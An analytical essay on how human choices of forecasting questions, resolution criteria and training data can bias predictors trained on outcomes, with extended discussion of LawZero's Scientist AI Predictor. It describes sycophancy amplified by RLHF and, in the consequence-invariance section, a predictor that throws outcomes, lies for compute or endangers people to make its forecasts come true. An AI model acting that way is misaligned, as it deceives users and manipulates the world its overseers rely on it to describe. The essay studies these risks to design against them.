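# How human choices of forecasting questions and resolution criteria can influence a predictor trained on outcomes

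## Forecasting questions, proper scores and approval

Forecasting means assigning a probability to a future event and checking later how good the probability was. People do this in tournaments and on prediction markets, and researchers now train language models to do it too. Here, a predictor is any system that takes a question or statement and returns a probability that it is true. A developer can train a predictor without having anyone rate its answers, by comparing its forecasts with what happened and rewarding the predictor for coming close.

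AI models can learn to tell their human raters what the raters like to hear, a familiar weakness of AI training. Training a predictor on outcomes seems to avoid this, but people, or programs they set up, still choose which questions the predictor gets, how those questions are worded and what counts as a yes. An approval channel is any route by which evaluators' likes or beliefs change what a predictor learns to say. The choice of questions and rules may open such a channel, and may also pass on evaluators' blind spots.

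### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question asks about a future event and has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where I is the information available before the forecast and Z = 1 means that the question resolves yes. So the predictor's target is a recorded yes, which usually means that the event people had in mind happened.

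In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give a complete example about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. Their company's software generated it, but each part has a counterpart on Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post forecasts. It is easier to see who decides what on Metaculus.

| Part | In the ceasefire question | Who decides it on Metaculus |
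|---|---|---|
| Wording | Will representatives of both nations sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026? | The author, then moderators who select and edit |
| Background | Summaries of ten news articles, dated November 21 to December 2, 2025 | The author |
| Deadline | March 1, 2026, for a forecast made on December 3, 2025 | The author |
| Resolution criteria | Authorised representatives must sign a written document; informal understandings and one-sided pauses do not count; official sources or major news outlets must confirm it | The author, with moderators' revisions |
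| Resolver | A fixed program with access to later news | Metaculus administrators only |
| The event | Whether the two governments sign | Nobody on the platform |

A question normally resolves on its resolution criteria, not its background section. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and small differences in them can change the answer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *If a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* has the condition that an agreement takes effect. Suppose the two governments had signed a document on February 27 for a truce starting on March 10. With a deadline of March 1, a test of signature gives yes and a test of taking effect gives no. Neither test is wrong, so whoever writes the question has to choose between them.

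The essay *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its literal wording departs from its intent, and treats the resolution criteria as a proxy for what the asker cares about. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators consider a version of this problem by asking whether a question is about a source's report or the underlying fact. When the World Health Organization announces the end of a pandemic, the announcement may itself be the thing to forecast. When NASA ranks the hottest years, most people care about the temperature, and NASA is only the means of measuring it. Metaculus assumes a question is about the underlying fact unless its author stresses otherwise.

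The resolver then applies the criteria and records a resolution, which serves as the training label. Metaculus marks a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but its criteria don't cover them. It doesn't score either kind of question. Some other resolutions are recorded but remain contested, which can put doubtful labels into training.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

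Write p for the predictor's probability and y for the resolution, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the squared difference, and lower is better:

(p − y)²

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the answer that came true, and higher is better:

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let q be the true probability of a yes. The score is then (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the average is

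q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain p, so the forecast does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected Brier score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

Suppose the true probability is 0.3, but the person who wrote the question believes it is 0.6. A predictor that reports 0.3 has an average Brier penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while one that reports the writer's 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. The formula doesn't include the writer's opinion, so the result holds whoever wrote the question. The average logarithmic score is also better for 0.3, at about −0.61 compared with −0.79 for 0.6, using natural logarithms.

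Plausible-looking scores can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. If the true probability is 0.3, a forecaster who reports p has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is highest when p is 0.

The proof does not depend on where q comes from. q is the probability of a yes given all of the predictor's input, including the text of the question. If questions phrased in a certain way nearly always resolve no, the phrasing is evidence, and a predictor that uses it will score better. The proof also assumes that the predictor's report does not change q. This assumption is close to consequence-invariance, a term from the Scientist AI proposal, which is a formal design for an honest predictor.

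A proper score makes the true probability the best answer to each question considered separately. If a predictor could give every question its own ideal answer, its forecasts would not depend on how often each kind of question came up. But real models treat some different questions alike. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two kinds of question whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. If the kinds are equally common, its best shared answer is 0.4. If the 0.2 kind is three times as common, the best answer drops to 0.3. The question distribution, meaning how often each kind of question appears, changes the forecast even though nobody has expressed a view on any answer.

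### Training on outcomes

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model's forecasts according to how events turned out. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used this method in *Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026.

1. Software froze a collection of English-language news at a cutoff date and used it to draft a yes-or-no question about something that would be settled later.
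2. The predictor, a language model called Qwen3-32B, read the question and news from before the cutoff. It reasoned through the question four separate times and produced four probabilities.
3. The resolver, a second language model that training left unchanged, looked up later news and recorded the outcome. It did not see the forecasts.
4. The training program gave each forecast its logarithmic score and subtracted the average of the four.
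5. An update to the predictor made the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind below-average ones less likely.

The events had all resolved before training began, so there was no wait for outcomes. They resolved after Qwen3-32B's knowledge cutoff, which was meant to prevent the model from answering from memory.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a question that resolves no. Their scores are −0.22, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.20, with an average of −0.62. Subtracting the average gives about +0.40, +0.26, −0.07 and −0.58, so the update shifts the model toward the reasoning that led to the lower forecasts. A yes would have shifted it the other way. A single update can shift the model the wrong way, because a good forecast of 0.3 scores worse than a bad forecast of 0.7 whenever the unlikely outcome happens, so the scoring rule reliably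 favors good forecasts only over many questions.

The training set had 5,120 automatically generated questions. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, which were not used in training, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model about seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211. This is good evidence that the method teaches more than the habits of one question generator. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their automated pipelines for writing and resolving questions may introduce biases or gaps in coverage. They also argue that a resolver which never sees the forecasts can add only noise when it errs. That seems too strong, because errors can be systematic. If a resolver reads a whole class of questions too strictly, the predictor learns to expect strict readings.

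*AlphaBet* (2026) extends the propriety result to agents that search for evidence and revise their forecasts over several dates. If the score is strictly proper and nothing about the outcome leaks into the dated material, whatever maximises the training reward also gives the best forecasts, even with an added reward for correct formatting. But training stops short of that optimum, so a person's choice among proper scores may still affect the forecasts. In their scoring-rule study, Turtel and colleagues trained the same model under five proper rules and got five somewhat different forecasters, with Brier scores from 0.165 to 0.173 on 965 held-out questions, compared with 0.186 before training. Most of the differences between rules are small, and the main comparison used one training run per rule.

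### Training on human ratings

In the usual alternative, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score such answers higher. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false.

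Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight bias in raters' preferences into a large bias in a model's answers. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model started out agreeing half the time, training at β = 5 raises its odds of agreeing to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so it agrees in 88% of its answers.

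Reward models in use show this tilt toward agreement, though on a minority of prompts. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

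Raters favor flattery less than this might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three large collections of human comparisons. Raters chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that came from cases where the user was right. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was +23.4 points among visitors to an open website and −2.3 points in a project that recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. So the pressure toward agreement exists but is uneven, and it depends a good deal on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

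A rater who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and rewards answers near 0.6 trains a model to say 0.6. Scoring forecasts against outcomes removes this particular influence, because a measure such as the Brier score depends only on the forecast and the recorded outcome.

### What "approval returning" could mean

If a developer replaces ratings with outcomes as the training signal, approval might still influence the predictor. That claim can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

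The most direct way human opinion could influence a predictor is by rewarding it for agreeing with evaluators. This requires somebody's opinion to enter the reward or the label, and sometimes a little does. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of Future-as-Label, used the Brier score as the reward, but its safeguards for stable training also deducted points for gibberish and could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes newer work that scores a forecaster's reasoning against written rubrics, because a forecast can come true by luck or fail despite good support. A rubric expresses an opinion about good reasoning, though it need not favour any particular probability.

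The person who resolves a question can also influence the predictor. If the same person writes a question and decides its answer, their view can affect both steps. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, but they have not tested this. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* bar authors from resolving their own public questions.

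A predictor could also learn to use author cues, meaning information that a question carries because of who wrote it, when or why. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer on the spot. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. The share of questions that resolve yes is a simpler cue. In the scoring-rule study above, 27% of the training questions resolved yes. A predictor that answered 0.27 to every question would score about 0.204 on the held-out questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5 and 0.165 for the best trained model. It would therefore get more than half of the best model's improvement over always answering 0.5 without reading any news.

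That 27% is partly due to most dramatic things failing to happen by a given date, and partly due to how question writers set their thresholds. As Metaculus points out, a heavy burden of proof tips a question toward no. Learning such habits is different from flattering the question writer, since a writer who keeps asking about disasters out of fear may teach the predictor to give disasters low odds. What the predictor has learned becomes a problem when someone with different habits starts writing the questions.

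The predictor gets no training on subjects that nobody asks about. Unasked questions also add nothing to its total score, so no test reveals the gap. Paleka and colleagues note that questions on forecasting platforms skew toward what competitive forecasters find interesting. Metaculus also omits some questions as a matter of policy. It excludes questions about when particular people will die, generally avoids questions that could reward harmful acts, and rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

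Other subjects get left out because precise resolution criteria for them are hard to write. Metaculus asks question writers to apply the clairvoyance test, which comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say for certain whether its criteria had been met. One of the platform's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. Metaculus suggests replacing such questions with several narrower ones, but someone then has to think of the right ones.

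## The Scientist AI Predictor and the conditions its honesty argument sets

Every question on a forecasting platform needs criteria that somebody can apply, which rules out many subjects. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing the Scientist AI Predictor, which could address those subjects. A user would enter a statement about the world, and the predictor would return the probability that it is true, whether or not anyone could check. The statement could be about rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 or a politician's private intentions.

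In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the Scientist AI Predictor's design and the conditions under which they expect its answers to be honest. The paper makes the strongest case so far that a developer can remove approval from a predictor's training. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor "never has any incentive to produce outputs based on what humans want to hear". The paper offers definitions, proofs and informal arguments but no experiments, so how far its argument applies in practice depends heavily on whether a real project could meet the conditions.

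### Separating facts from what people said

A model that learns to continue human text also learns the purposes and errors of the people who wrote it. LawZero addresses this with contextualization, which turns every item of training data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven result. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true, but not whether the claim itself is true.

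Posting "the Earth is flat" all over the internet would push a model with ordinary training toward repeating it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that after contextualization, these posts would mainly teach the model about the people who write such things. Praise and complaints are contextualized too, so the model treats an evaluator's opinion as a fact about the evaluator.

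The Predictor still has to work out what is true. When a source makes a claim, a component called the Explainer proposes reasons the source might have made it, such as the source's beliefs or motives. One of these reasons must always be that the claim is true, and the Predictor gives each reason a probability. This is how it would learn to judge claims about politics or psychology, where the dataset has few direct facts. Users phrase their queries in the factual form to ask whether something is true rather than what a person would say about it.

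### The posterior as the training target

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a prior, meaning a set of initial probabilities, and updating on all the data. Write P₀ for the prior, Dₙ for a fixed dataset of n records and Q(y | x) for the Predictor's probability that statement y is true in context x. The target for Q is

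Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The training loss must be zero if Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise, so it favours honest answers much as a proper scoring rule does. The honest answer here is the best conclusion from one prior and one set of records, and it may differ from the event's true probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that Pₙ can be wrong if the data are insufficient.

A skewed dataset can therefore produce a skewed target, and a Predictor that reproduces that target perfectly has zero loss. More training on the same records would not correct the skew. Any correction has to come from the prior or from other records.

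### Consequence-invariance

A predictor whose forecasts influence events can score well by making its forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that a system rewarded for its future accuracy might lie now to get more computing power later, or might get people killed to make the world easier to predict.

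The consequence-invariance rule forbids this. Training may not reward or select a Predictor because of what happens after it gives its answers, or because of what anyone expects or wants to happen. The rule also applies to choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Developers may compare checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed dataset, not by which copy forecasts best after release or which one users like most.

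The formal version is a symmetry condition. If someone swaps futures that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past unchanged, training must treat the correspondingly altered predictors alike. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where forecasting "up" makes an upward move more likely. A system trying to bring the number to 10 would lean toward "up" at both 5 and −5. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot do this, because if it gives "up" a probability of 0.6 at 5, it must give it 0.4 at −5. It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The condition applies to the training process because a half-trained Predictor's uneven errors will break the symmetry.

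Consequence-invariance rules out training the Predictor on a rater's approval of its answers, because that approval is a consequence of giving them. But curators choose the records before the Predictor has answered anything, so the rule does not prevent their tastes from influencing the dataset.

### A fixed dataset instead of a stream of questions

Observations made after the Scientist AI Predictor's release can enter its training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset, for a later run. The Predictor does not learn by making forecasts and receiving a score as each question resolves. If it did, and if people could read the forecasts, its score would depend on events that the forecasts may have influenced.

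Outcome-based reinforcement learning can come closer to this when it uses events that have already resolved. In Turtel and colleagues' Future-as-Label method, every event had resolved before training began, so no forecast could influence its own outcome. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could adapt existing language models in a similar way, by having them predict past events from earlier data. The case against rewarding consequences therefore also applies to forecasters trained on past questions.

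Scientist AI's treatment of data is harder to apply to an ordinary forecaster, which takes each resolution as the right answer. The Scientist AI dataset would normally record a resolution as a claim by whoever made the ruling. The posterior can also account for how records entered the dataset, whereas an ordinary forecaster learns the patterns in whatever questions it gets. Scientist AI should therefore be better protected against biased selection, if the Predictor can infer the bias.

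### Which records get into the dataset

For each place in the dataset, the formal model has a selection variable that identifies which statement the collectors observed. The posterior is conditional both on the recorded statements being true and on those statements having been selected. Conditioning on selection matters when people are more likely to record some answers than others.

Suppose that a trial favours a drug 80% of the time if the drug works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. A well-meaning team collects every favourable trial but only a quarter of the unfavourable ones, because those get less publicity. Someone who ignored this selection would double the odds that the drug works with each favourable trial, so ten in a row would take them from even odds to 1,024 to 1. But favourable trials would make up about 94% of the collection if the drug works and 73% if it doesn't, so each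 one should multiply the odds by only about 1.29, and ten in a row should bring them to roughly 13 to 1.

The posterior can make this correction if the data reveal the team's habits, but they may not. A collection that is 94% favourable could come from a drug that works and a team that keeps one in four unfavourable trials, or equally well from a drug that doesn't work and a team that keeps one in 24. If nobody knows how many trials took place, collecting more trials in the same way cannot distinguish the two explanations, and the answer depends on their prior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues place the selection variables outside the equations of their causal models and do not specify how the prior should describe collectors' habits.

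They do require the data to be informative. As the dataset grows, it must come to tell us as much about the true causal model, W, as all the observable variables, O, would:

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The drug dataset fails this test because the missing trials would have settled the question. So an ordinary bias can break one of the argument's conditions even when nobody has bad intentions. The Predictor could still match its target, but we would have no reason to expect the target to approach the best answer that the observable evidence allows.

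The same test can detect the neglect of events that people sometimes record, but not of events that they never record. A statement counts as directly observable only if the collection process has some chance of selecting it. If nobody would ever record a certain kind of event, and nothing else in the data implies it, the event drops out of O and its absence no longer counts as lost information. The honesty argument still holds in this case, but it covers fewer statements. For the events left out, the Predictor should rely on its prior and whatever it can infer from related subjects.

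*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, objects more broadly that a system must take actions or make causal assumptions to tell whether an observed correlation comes from a cause, a reverse cause, a common cause or selection bias. A commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. Bengio and colleagues already build the first assumption into their causal models, but the second would let shared human beliefs influence the predictor again.

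A passive system can learn about causes from experiments that other people ran, if its dataset includes them, so the objection is too strong if it means that such a system cannot learn about causes at all. The objection is more convincing where nobody has run the relevant experiment, and people's interests strongly influence which experiments they run.

### Neutrality and deliberate manipulation

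The safety argument also requires "neutral target construction", meaning that the prior and the dataset should serve purely as sources of knowledge. Separately, Bengio and colleagues do not analyze adversarial data selection, in which someone picks records so that the deployed posterior will bring about a particular effect. They think this would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident.

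A curator's preference for interesting subjects can bias a predictor if it is tied to the answers, but may otherwise do little harm. Fornasiere and colleagues remark that a classifier has a preference if its training artificially gives double weight to one class. If a kind of event happens 30% of the time and yes cases count double, the forecast with the best score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. A curator who keeps every yes case but unintentionally loses half of the no cases has the same effect on an ordinary forecaster. Losing half of all the cases at random would leave the best forecast at 0.30, with less evidence for it.

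A bias toward certain subjects mostly limits what the Scientist AI Predictor is good at, but if the questions favor certain answers, that can change the probabilities it is trained to give. The selection variables may let it correct for this second bias, though the drug example shows that it won't always succeed.

Bengio and colleagues' main reply is that the prior should be broad, for example one that favours causal models with short descriptions. Under a typical prior of this kind, each additional bit of description halves a model's initial probability. This prevents people from handpicking the theories they like, and evidence can overcome a moderate initial disadvantage. A ten-bit disadvantage is a factor of 1,024, which ten independent observations can cancel if each is twice as likely under the longer model. But if two explanations fit the data equally well, the shorter one keeps its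 initial advantage.

They also have a safety theorem, which limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 10, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100,000. The reason for expecting R to be tiny is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the example of a mental-health chatbot, the Predictor would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. Purely as an illustration, if each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

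This offers little reassurance about biased records, because people's tastes are not independent, and a shared liking for good news could skew thousands of records in the same direction. The theorem also measures the Predictor's errors against Pₙ and uses Pₙ's estimates to determine what is dangerous, so it would not count a bias already in Pₙ as an error, or a hazard that the records don't reveal as a danger. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards.

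Fornasiere and colleagues accept that human science reflects the questions people care about, and think it should. They want the predictor to be disinterested, but much of its evidence would come from that science.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

The Predictor can discount a communication act if the source seems unreliable, but its posterior gives a factual observation a probability of 1 whatever the other records suggest. Choosing which statements to record as fact is therefore one of the most direct ways for designers to influence the answers.

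By default, contextualization treats a record as a communication act rather than a verified fact. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would mark whole databases as verified or not, without needing to judge individual statements. That makes it harder to slip in agreeable facts one at a time, but one bad decision about a database could introduce many errors with the same slant. Bengio is "pretty sure" that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. This seems reasonable for scattered mistakes such as noisy measurements, but much less so for mistakes that all lean the same way.

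The line between factual statements and claims is also less clear than the definitions suggest. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is a scientific conclusion, not a measurement or a proof. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues say that the dataset would treat scientific theories as claims. Hardly anyone disputes the danger of smoking, but designers with the same latitude could also label as fact a conclusion that only they find obvious.

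Designers would have few chances to enter their views on contested social questions as facts. Bengio expects the verified records to come mainly from mathematics, computer programs and scientific observations, and says that their main purpose is to teach the Predictor the factual form. But the form's meaning could change when the Predictor applies it to other subjects. In politics, "x is true" might come to mean something closer to "respectable sources agree on x", and human approval would then influence the Predictor's answers again.

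Bengio and colleagues reply by appealing to semantic anchoring. The Predictor has to use the same statement to explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims from many sources. A strange reading of the statement would need a longer description and explain less, so training should favour the intended one. This argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth, where many measurements contradict the claim that it is flat, but less convincing where nearly all sources share a mistake and nobody has measured anything. In those cases, reading the statement as "widely believed" would explain the records about as well as reading it as "true". Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be uncertain in such cases, and they describe their assumptions about meaning as premises that developers should test.

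In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on how to get a model to reveal what it has learned, Bengio (2025) said he could not completely rule out the problem of this kind of drift. He suggested checking whether statements keep the meaning a normal language model would give them. This check might catch odd readings, but it could miss confusions the language model shares.

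### Accuracy on the questions people ask

Bengio and colleagues argue that the deployed Predictor will be accurate across the mix of queries people give it. They assume that, as training continues, the share of those queries on which the Predictor's answer Q differs noticeably from the posterior Pₙ falls toward zero. From this they prove that the Predictor will rarely give a confident answer that the posterior does not support. With a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, an answer above 0.95 counts as a failure when the posterior is below 0.9.

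How rarely the Predictor is overconfident depends on what its users ask. Suppose one query in 10,000 concerns a neglected disease, and the Predictor is overconfident on all of these and no others. Its failure rate is 0.01%. If a health agency then adopts the system and such queries increase to one in 100, the failure rate rises to 1%, although the Predictor has not changed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident answers to rare queries may remain after any finite amount of training.

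An ordinary bias in what people ask is consistent with this guarantee, because the guarantee does not cover each query separately. But the bias makes the guarantee weakest for people who ask unusual questions, and they may have no way of knowing this.

Designers also choose how much weight each kind of query gets in training. These weights matter for the same reason as an ordinary forecaster's question distribution: real training stops short of the ideal, and the Predictor will probably do best on the queries with the most weight. Those may not be the queries users later ask. The authors assume that the Predictor converges on users' queries, but they don't derive this from the training weights.

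Under the proposal, where the Predictor is weak, it can give a probability far from 0 and 1, and the program around it, called the scaffold, can decline to answer. Bengio also wants the system to estimate how far to trust each probability. The system would then visibly refuse some questions it would otherwise have answered with a confident guess, which is an improvement. But it has to recognise when its predictions are unreliable, and it would have had the least practice at this on neglected subjects.

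### The harmful event and the release of answers

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event, H, that the designers have specified. It compares the log-odds of H with and without the answer's release, and withholds the answer if release would increase them by at least a set threshold. If release would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

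Bengio and colleagues say that people should define H, and that doing so well is a very difficult problem, which they do not solve. In the 2025 talk, Bengio called the choice of red lines a social choice and said he hopes it will be democratic. Bengio and colleagues argue in the paper that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the deployed safeguard and the analysis of the system. But H also affects training, since another requirement reserves a minimum share of training for queries about it. The definition therefore influences where the Predictor becomes accurate, though not which answer is correct.

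A biased definition of harm would mostly affect which forecasts users see. Suppose a health ministry counts the loss of public confidence as a harm. Its system might withhold unfavorable forecasts about a vaccination campaign and release the favorable ones. Every published probability could be honest, yet the published set would make the campaign look better than the full set would. If a later dataset included the published forecasts and the public's reactions to them, the filter would also affect what the next Predictor learned.

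When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one probability can be correct for the same question. For example, a published 10% chance of a bank run could keep depositors calm, making 10% correct, while a published 90% could start a panic and make 90% correct. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing between such forecasts without regard to their consequences, for instance by taking the one that commits to the least about the future. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the safer forecast, as long as the criteria are explicit and open to audit. Under that rule, the designers' preferences would determine which accurate forecast is published.

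## Questions taken from prediction markets

The Scientist AI Predictor is still only a design. Developers who train forecasters today need thousands of questions with recorded answers, and prediction markets supply them. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out only if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a contract that would pay $1 implies a probability of about 30%.

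Prediction markets list questions that people want to bet on, and researchers keep only some of them. The predictor's training therefore depends on what interests bettors and what suits researchers.

### Two agents that learned from market questions

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a search agent made by training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions.

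1. The agent received a question, its resolution criteria and a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before the question resolved.
2. Over at most ten turns, it could run three web searches, read pages and look up financial data. Filters blocked prediction-market sites and tried to remove anything from after the cutoff.
3. It submitted a probability and earned one minus its Brier score. Giving no answer earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 it would get for answering 0.5.
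4. It attempted each question eight times, and training favoured the better-scoring attempts, as in Future-as-Label.

On 265 later questions, the trained agent had an average Brier score of 0.254. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools, and three other commercial models did worse by 0.019 to 0.032. Answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25, so none of these systems beat a constant guess. The market price, which the agents could not see, scored 0.189 on the same questions. Training did make the agent's probabilities more trustworthy, reducing the average gap between its stated confidence and how often events happened from 0.185 to 0.128. After training, it also answered nearly every question, up from 79%.

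A month later, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* introduced DeepForecaster, an agent trained on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi and on questions written by a language model. To produce the latter, the developers collected about 800 web sources on finance, politics, sport, technology and entertainment, and had the model write questions that a reader of each source would naturally ask. They used 1,646 questions to teach the agent a way of taking notes and 680 more for reinforcement learning.

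DeepForecaster's training used the rubrics mentioned earlier instead of the outcomes of these questions. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded the agent's searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes without seeing the outcomes, and any stretch of work with invented facts earned −1. The proof for proper scores therefore does not cover this training, which depends on how GLM-5.2 grades reasoning. Its grading seems to work fairly well in practice. On 126 Polymarket questions, the better of two trained versions scored 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for the market price.

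DeepForecaster's much better score (0.147, against 0.254 for the search agent) is weak evidence that it is the better forecaster. Most of its test questions were about the next day's events, and the market's forecasts also scored better on DeepForecaster's question set than on the search agent's.

### What people bet on

Sport makes up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% on Polymarket, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026). The author, who runs a company that provides AI forecasters, sorted through about 194,000 markets and found 6,797 that might be useful to anyone besides the bettors. That count depends on one person's idea of usefulness, but the trading figures also show which subjects attract little betting. When Kalshi launched in 2021, it ran weekly questions about COVID-19 cases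 and vaccinations, which attracted an average of $8,000 each. The median market on risks such as wars and bank failures attracts $82,000.

Question sets drawn from these sites differ widely in their mix of topics. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) found that sport made up 95.5% of the candidate questions on Polymarket and 92.2% on Kalshi in September 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that sport made up 27.7% of a sample of 300 Kalshi questions from late 2025. In the Polymarket part of the dataset behind *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), sport is 3% and politics 63%. Afifi's team reports 40% politics and 34% cryptocurrency and finance, and doesn't list sport as a topic.

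Some of this variation is due to timing, as sports betting has grown quickly, and some is due to the researchers' choices. Tao and colleagues found only 279 of their 6,754 candidates eligible, and then set quotas by subject so that sport would not dominate. Bettors decide which questions are available, but a developer can change the mixture a great deal by choosing among them.

ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, combines questions from several platforms with questions that software generates from databases. Paleka and colleagues reproduced the benchmark's breakdown by topic in June 2025, using counts from its 2024 launch.

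| Topic | All sources | Polymarket | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 3,353 | 12 | 109 |
| Economics and business | 899 | 154 | 55 |
| Sport | 688 | 468 | 18 |
| Politics and governance | 335 | 188 | 128 |
| Health and biology | 297 | 3 | 71 |
| Science and technology | 259 | 15 | 172 |
| Arts and recreation | 117 | 65 | 10 |
| Environment and energy | 98 | 7 | 37 |
| Other | 356 | 2 | 122 |
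| Total | 6,402 | 914 | 722 |

Just over half of Polymarket's questions were about sport, compared with 2% of those from Metaculus, where people forecast without betting money. Health made up 0.3% of Polymarket's questions and 10% of those from Metaculus.

The topic labels also make the collection look broader than it was. Of the 3,353 security questions, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, and used one of two templates. The more common template asked whether a country would have more events of some type, such as riots, over 30 days than its recent average. Of the 297 health questions, 215 came from Wikipedia and asked whether a vaccine for some disease would exist by a given date. More than half of the environment questions asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on one day than on another. A forecaster could do well on all these questions while knowing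 little about hospitals or climate policy.

These counts describe ForecastBench's question bank, but its tests have a different mixture. For each round, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) take equal numbers of questions from every source, then try to balance the topics within each source. ACLED supplied half of the bank but, as one of nine sources, only about a ninth of the ordinary questions in a round.

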